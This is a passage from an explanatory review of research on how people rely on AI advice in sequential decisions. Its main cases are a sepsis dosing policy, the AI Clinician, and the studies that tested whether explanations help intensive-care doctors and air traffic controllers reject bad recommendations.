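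With the best threshold (about 0.1), players did 29.65% better than people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.31% better than the AI agent playing alone (p = 0.01). By these figures, the agent alone was about 28% better than people alone, so letting it play alone would have achieved most of the improvement. The players' lead over the agent may be slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best of many thresholds using the same games.

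People who receive advice often do worse than they would by accepting all of it, as in Spillner and colleagues' study, so even a small improvement on the agent's performance is notable. In the wildfire game, people didn't have to know when to trust the agent, because the system had already removed the choices it rated as poor.

This also means we can't use the experiment to assess appropriate reliance. Players could not overrule the system by choosing a tile it had excluded, and the researchers did not measure trust. In the stockroom, a manager with 5 units in stock would have to order 10, even if she knew that the street would be closed tomorrow. The researchers argue that people can contribute knowledge the agent lacks, but a narrow set of options may exclude the action they would choose because of it. No group received an explanation together with a free choice, so the study doesn't show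 whether limiting people's options works better than explaining the advice.

### Why the best policy may not be the best advice

If people can ignore advice, a policy that would be best if they always followed it may be bad to recommend. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2024), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model this by assuming that people follow a share θ of the recommendations and otherwise do what they usually do:

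actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy.

One example amounts to a choice between two routes. The usual route leads to a place that gives a reward of 1 in every period from then on. The better route leads to the same place and gives an extra 0.1 along the way, but it has a second junction, where people habitually turn into a dead end that gives no reward. The usual route doesn't pass that junction, so people who stay on it never notice this bad habit.

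With a discount factor of 0.5, the usual route is worth 0.50 and the better one 0.55. If people follow each recommendation with probability θ, the expected reward is

θ × (0.05 + 0.5θ) + (1 − θ) × 0.5.

The first part covers people who take the better route, and only a share θ of them also turn correctly at the second junction. The second part covers people who stay on the usual route.

| Recommendations followed | Expected reward |
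|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.55 |

Recommending the usual route is at least as good unless people follow more than 90% of the recommendations. An explanation that raised adherence from 20% to 50% would lower the expected reward, although every recommendation is correct. One that raised it from 50% to 80% would help, but people would still be worse off than with no advice. Researchers who measured only how often people followed good advice would count both as improvements.

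The harm comes from individuals mixing the two policies. If half of the people always followed the advice and the other half never did, the average reward would be 0.525, which is higher than without advice. Researchers therefore can't predict the result from an average adherence of 50% alone. They also need to know whether the same person follows one recommendation and ignores the next.

Mixing the two policies can also help. If the supposed dead end gave a reward of 2 per period instead of nothing, people who followed half of the recommendations would have an expected reward of 0.65, more than either policy achieves alone. This is possible only because the recommended policy would no longer be the best one.

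Grand-Clément and Pauphilet find the best advice for a given θ by calculating action values assuming that people will also follow only a share θ of later recommendations. The algorithm then avoids sending people into situations where their usual choices would lead to bad outcomes. Designers would need to use past decisions to estimate what people usually do and how often they follow advice.

Real workers often overrule such systems. In a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants rejected 71% of an algorithm's recommendations, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. But their changes increased profitability for products in a growth stage, perhaps because the algorithm had little past data on them. In Alibaba's warehouses, Sun and colleagues (2022) adjusted the recommended box sizes for orders where workers were likely to overrule the algorithm.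 Workers then deviated from the recommendations 19.3% less, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

In the kitchen game, more than half of the players given the algorithm's less popular tip did not follow it, but as a group, the players given that tip still finished faster than those given the popular one. In the model, people fall back on fixed habits when they don't follow advice, but these players changed the rest of their strategy as they learned.

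Newer models allow adherence to vary more. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) models people's actions as depending on both the recommendation and the situation. A driver might, for example, accept a suggested speed on an empty road but not in heavy traffic. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models how past recommendations affect later adherence. Difficult daily exercises can tire patients and make them less likely to follow the next recommendation, while success can make them more confident. Adherence can also grow as people see that advice works. In the kitchen game, the share of players who followed the algorithm's tip doubled over four rounds, so a designer who judged the tip by the first round would have underestimated its value.

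## Do explanations help professionals reject bad recommendations?

There is no good evidence that explanations help professionals reject bad recommendations. In experiments with intensive-care doctors, explanations made advice seem more useful but didn't change how far doctors followed it. One experiment included dangerous advice, but every participant saw explanations, so it can't show whether they helped. Clinicians have had more success finding bad advice by reviewing simulated courses of treatment before a system reaches the ward.

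### A policy for treating sepsis

Most of this evidence concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Far too much or too little of either can kill, and nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient. Each dose affects what the patient needs next, so choosing doses is a sequential task.

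Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, introduced a learned policy for choosing these doses. Using the records of 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital, they

1. cut each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, described by 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results,
2. sorted the blocks into 750 states by similarity,
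3. sorted the treatments into 25 actions (five levels of fluid combined with five levels of vasopressor),
4. estimated how patients move between states after each action, and
5. calculated the policy with the highest expected reward, where survival for 90 days earns 100 points and death costs 100.

A state is therefore a group of similar patients, and the AI Clinician recommends the same treatment for everyone in it. On average, it recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In a second set of records, from 128 hospitals, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have recommended them 30% of the time.

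### Why its advice is hard to grade

A patient's record shows only what happened after the treatment the doctors chose. Nobody observes what would have happened under the other one. Trying out an untested policy could harm patients, so Komorowski and colleagues estimated its value from old records, a procedure known as off-policy evaluation. Their method gives each patient's course a weight:

weight = product over all steps of (probability that the policy gives this treatment) / (probability that doctors give it)

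estimated value = Σ (weight × outcome) / Σ weight.

The estimate gives much more weight to treatment courses in which the doctors happened to act as the policy would have. Close matches are rare in long courses. The average course has about 14 steps, and if the doctors and the policy agreed half of the time, independently at each step, only one 14-step course in 16,384 would match throughout. The estimate can therefore depend on a small and unusual group of patients.

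By this method, the policy scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9 in the second set of records, on a scale from −100 to 100. But the method can also rate giving no drugs above what doctors did. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, explain that the estimate for "no drugs" uses only patients who received none, who are the healthiest. They argue that the AI Clinician doesn't benefit from this bias, because it recommends more vasopressors rather than fewer. Their reply is fair, but the patients who match the policy could differ from the rest in other ways.

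Komorowski and colleagues also concede that little can be inferred when the policy and the doctors differ, which is when a doctor at the bedside most needs to know who is right. They describe the system as a proof of concept, far from ready for use as a medical device.

### What 24 clinicians did with the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding on treatment for four real patients from the records. For fluids and for vasopressors, they chose whether to start or increase the treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. The display held more information with each new patient:

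| Patient | What the clinician saw besides the patient's data |
|---|---|
| First | nothing |
| Second | the recommendation in words |
| Third | the recommendation and the five measurements that did most to place the patient in their state |
| Fourth | the recommendation and a chart of five possible treatments, with their estimated values and how often doctors had chosen each |

Clinicians made the same choice as the AI in 33% of cases when they hadn't seen its advice and in about 42% when they had, whichever display they used. Each figure comes from 24 decisions, so the difference is two decisions.

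Clinicians rated the AI's usefulness 0.83 points higher (out of 7) when they saw the five measurements than when they saw the recommendation alone (p = 0.018), and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher (p < 0.001). They also rated the cases as harder when they had the chart of treatments than when they had no AI (p = 0.003). Since everyone saw the displays in the same order, growing familiarity with the system may account for part of these differences.

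From what the clinicians said while deciding, Sivaraman and colleagues identified four patterns:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | it never influenced their decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | they often adopted parts of it |
| Consider | 3 | they either followed it completely or decided alone |
| Trust | 2 | they accepted at least part of it every time |

The AI's advice had no apparent influence on 45 of the 72 decisions made with it. Clinicians changed their plan completely to match the advice in 12 decisions. Yet about 30 decisions agreed with the AI, so many of these matches were probably coincidences, and counting only agreement would have overestimated reliance.

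Simple counts of accepted and rejected recommendations would also have missed partial agreement. One doctor had no objection to a small dose of vasopressor, but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug only if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. A simple count would record this as a rejection, although the doctor might end up giving both treatments. The policy plans in four-hour blocks, and several clinicians were unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for that long. The designers' grouping of doses also caused trouble. One clinician compared a recommendation of 75 ml of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

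The explanations gave clinicians little help in judging a dose. The five measurements show why a patient belongs to a state but not why patients in that state should receive vasopressors. In the stockroom, this would be justifying an order of 10 units by saying that a stock of 5 counts as low. One clinician had assumed that a recommendation depended on the pressure in the central veins, found a kidney measurement on the chart instead, and spent extra effort guessing at the connection.

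Eleven clinicians said they would want to examine the patient further, such as by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The AI Clinician has no access to the results of such tests, just as the stockroom policy has no information about the upcoming street closure. A clinician who has the test results could have a good reason to overrule advice that follows correctly from the recorded data.

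Sivaraman and colleagues chose moments when the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done. But nobody knows the right treatment for these patients, so the study can't show whether the clinicians who ignored the advice were right to.

### Dosing with and without an explanation

A larger experiment better isolated the effect of the explanation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe exact doses for the next hour. After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients, some with no advice and others with one of three kinds of additional information. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information changed the doses.

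| Additional information | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses other doctors had given | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's dose with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice shifted both doses significantly, with or without the explanation, but seeing the other doctors' doses did not. The explanation had no measurable additional effect. It listed the five measurements in which the patient was most typical of their state, so it had the same weakness as the explanation in Sivaraman and colleagues' study.

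The shifts include dose changes in either direction. They show that the advice influenced doctors, but not whether they moved towards it or whether their new doses were better.

Doctors took 83 seconds per case with the explanation and 79 with the advice alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They may have given the explanation little thought. Some commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. On average, doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and each doctor's rating did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

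Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have been too basic to persuade anyone, or that the advice alone may have already persuaded everyone open to it. A more persuasive explanation would not necessarily be better. They cite a non-medical experiment by Shafti and colleagues (2022), in which people shifted further toward advice that came with an explanation, but a good explanation had no more effect than a poor one. They also cite Jacobs and colleagues (2021), who gave clinicians deliberately poor antidepressant recommendations and found that explanations did not protect them from being misled.

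### When the advice is dangerous

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch dangerous doses. They wrote the recommendations themselves so they would know which doses were dangerous. They had 38 doctors treat six patients in a simulated ward, with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. The advice was safe for four patients, but for the other two it was an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both treatments.

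The doctors prescribed doses, saw the AI's advice with its explanations, and prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the recommended dose.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |

The study's abstract gives a higher rejection rate for unsafe advice, 92%, which also counts doctors who would not have stopped the dose but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Without that help, about 13 of the 76 dangerous recommendations would have gone ahead. Doctors would probably miss more errors in practice, since a moderately wrong dose is harder to recognise than an extreme one.

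The doctors stopped 29% of the safe advice, so a good deal of acceptable advice would have gone unused. Stopping it was not always a mistake, because a dose can be safe without being the best, and the doctors' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely.

The experiment can't show what the explanations contributed, because every doctor saw the same four kinds together:

- how much higher the recommended action's value was than the values of the alternatives
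- how the new doses would change the predicted risk of death in the short term
- which five measurements had contributed most to the recommendation
- which three past cases had influenced the policy most.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) looked for indirect evidence by counting how often 19 of these doctors fixed their gaze on each part of the room.

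| Average number of times the gaze rested on | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| The whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| An explanation | 75 | 94 |

Nagendran and colleagues found no sign that doctors turned to the explanations when the advice was dangerous. Only the increase for the whole screen was significant (p = 0.002). This evidence is weak, because the count for the explanations also rose by about a quarter, compared with 37% for the whole screen, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect such a difference reliably.

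A bigger problem is that the explanations for a patient were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so they could hardly reveal what was wrong with the unsafe one. A real policy's explanations would change with the dose, which might give doctors something to question. The experiment therefore tests whether doctors look for help in an explanation, but not whether a faithful explanation would help them.

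Doctors were more likely to want a colleague's opinion after seeing unsafe advice (57% of cases) than before seeing any advice (40%, p = 0.016). Junior doctors asked far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). But colleagues can also mislead. When the nurse argued for the dangerous dose, two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and allowed it.

### Reviewing whole courses of treatment

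Clinicians can also look for bad advice while the designers can still change the policy. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician and searched for suspicious cases, in which the policy either recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave or expected a much better outcome than the patient had. For each selected patient, they simulated five courses under the policy and compared them with the real course and the medical notes.

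The first patient was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors were gently removing excess fluid. For patients in her state, doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml and a substantial dose of vasopressor, which would probably have increased the risk of fluid in her lungs. In two of the five simulated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, although doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug and keep watching them before discharge.

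The second patient had pneumonia and advanced lung cancer, and died. In all five simulated courses he survived for at least 90 days, even though the policy could adjust only fluids and vasopressors, which do not treat cancer.

Two strange cases don't prove that a policy is faulty. When an earlier critic presented a single patient, Komorowski and colleagues rejected the criticism as "proof-by-example". Ji and colleagues therefore used the two cases to decide what to check in the full data, where they found three problems.

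Only six patients in the first patient's state had received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who had received the usual treatment, 148 (92%) survived. The policy recommends the rare treatment because its observed survival rate is higher. But if both treatments had the same 92% survival rate, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time (0.92⁶), so their survival is almost no evidence that the rare treatment is better.

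Among simulated courses that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient still on vasopressors, compared with 4.9% of the real ones. One likely reason is that the data record only the highest dose in each four-hour block, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last block appears to have left while still taking it.

The researchers' data stop after 20 blocks, even if the patient is still in intensive care, and the model treats this cutoff as the end of the stay. It therefore learns that a critically ill patient may leave at any moment. Komorowski and colleagues had reported that simulated courses lasted 14.51 blocks on average, very close to the real average of 14.42. Ji and colleagues found that the course lengths matched poorly despite the similar averages, because too many simulated courses were short.

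The first problem also bears on Komorowski and colleagues' safety claim that the AI Clinician doesn't suggest treatments that doctors almost never used. Their evidence was that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had received it. In Ji and colleagues' version, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment only 1.5% of the time in the 100 states where it was rarest. The usual treatment in 99 of these states included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87.

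This kind of review gives clinicians information that an explanation of one dose leaves out. A bedside doctor who saw the recommended dose and five important measurements would not learn that the policy predicted the patient would go home that afternoon. The doctor could refuse the dose for this patient, but the policy would make the same recommendation for the next one. A reviewer has time to read the notes, knows what happened to the real patient, and can ask the designers to correct the fault for all patients.

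This method misses mistakes that the doctors and the policy share, just as summaries of disagreements between two game-playing agents miss mistakes that both agents make. A simulated course can also look sensible and be wrong. Ji and colleagues did not measure whether the review changed anyone's trust or reliance. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing doctors predicted courses at the bedside as well, but have not tested this.

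### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers make sequential decisions under more time pressure than most doctors. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes simulations with 35 working controllers in two European countries. The researchers first recorded how each controller resolved conflicts between aircraft, then varied whether the system's advice resembled that controller's own solutions, the group's average solution or an optimised one. They also varied whether the display showed a simple line, a more detailed diagram, or the diagram with text.

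Controllers' acceptance and ratings of advice were affected by how closely it resembled their own solutions. They responded better to optimised advice when it left about as much space between aircraft as they preferred. This makes acceptance a doubtful sign of appropriate reliance, because a system that copied a controller perfectly would have all its advice accepted but would never correct the controller's mistakes. One of Sivaraman and colleagues' clinicians wanted something similar, proposing to judge the AI by how often it agreed with the clinician's own decisions.

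In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched two types of agent direct simulated traffic. They found the explanations helpful "to some extent" and considered it essential for trust to see how the agents made decisions. These preliminary findings are about what controllers thought while watching, so they don't show whether the controllers would have stepped in at the right moment.

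### When checking is worth the effort

Explanations can also increase the harm from bad advice. In a 2026 experiment, 228 evaluators judged innovation proposals, and written rationales increased wrongful rejections. The evaluators made one-off decisions, so the result may not carry over to sequential tasks.

Other evidence shows that explanations can reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain, and its experiments support this. On harder tasks, explanations reduced overreliance compared with showing only the AI's prediction. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when people could earn a bonus for doing the task properly.

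On this account, checking is worthwhile if

(chance that the advice is bad) × (loss that checking would prevent) > cost of checking.

Suppose the stockroom policy wrongly advises ordering nothing one time in twenty, and a check always catches the error. When the shelf is empty, following the bad advice costs €31.38, so checking saves €1.57 on average. If a check takes €3 worth of the manager's time, it makes sense to accept the advice unchecked. If a better display reduces that to €1, checking is worthwhile. With 5 units in stock, the same error costs only €3.81 and checking saves €0.19 on average, so even the €1 check isn't worthwhile. Some overreliance is therefore reasonable, provided that people check when the stakes are high.

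This could explain the hospital results, although none of those experiments varied how much effort checking took. A doctor who sees a list of important measurements still has to decide whether the dose suits the patient, and the list may add to that work. An extreme dose is easy to catch without any explanation, because the doctor only has to compare it with their own plan.

Explanations might be more useful if they gave doctors a prediction they could quickly check. Vasopressors take effect within about half an hour, so a system could display the blood pressure predicted for that time. If the prediction was wrong, the doctor would have a reason to doubt the next recommended dose.
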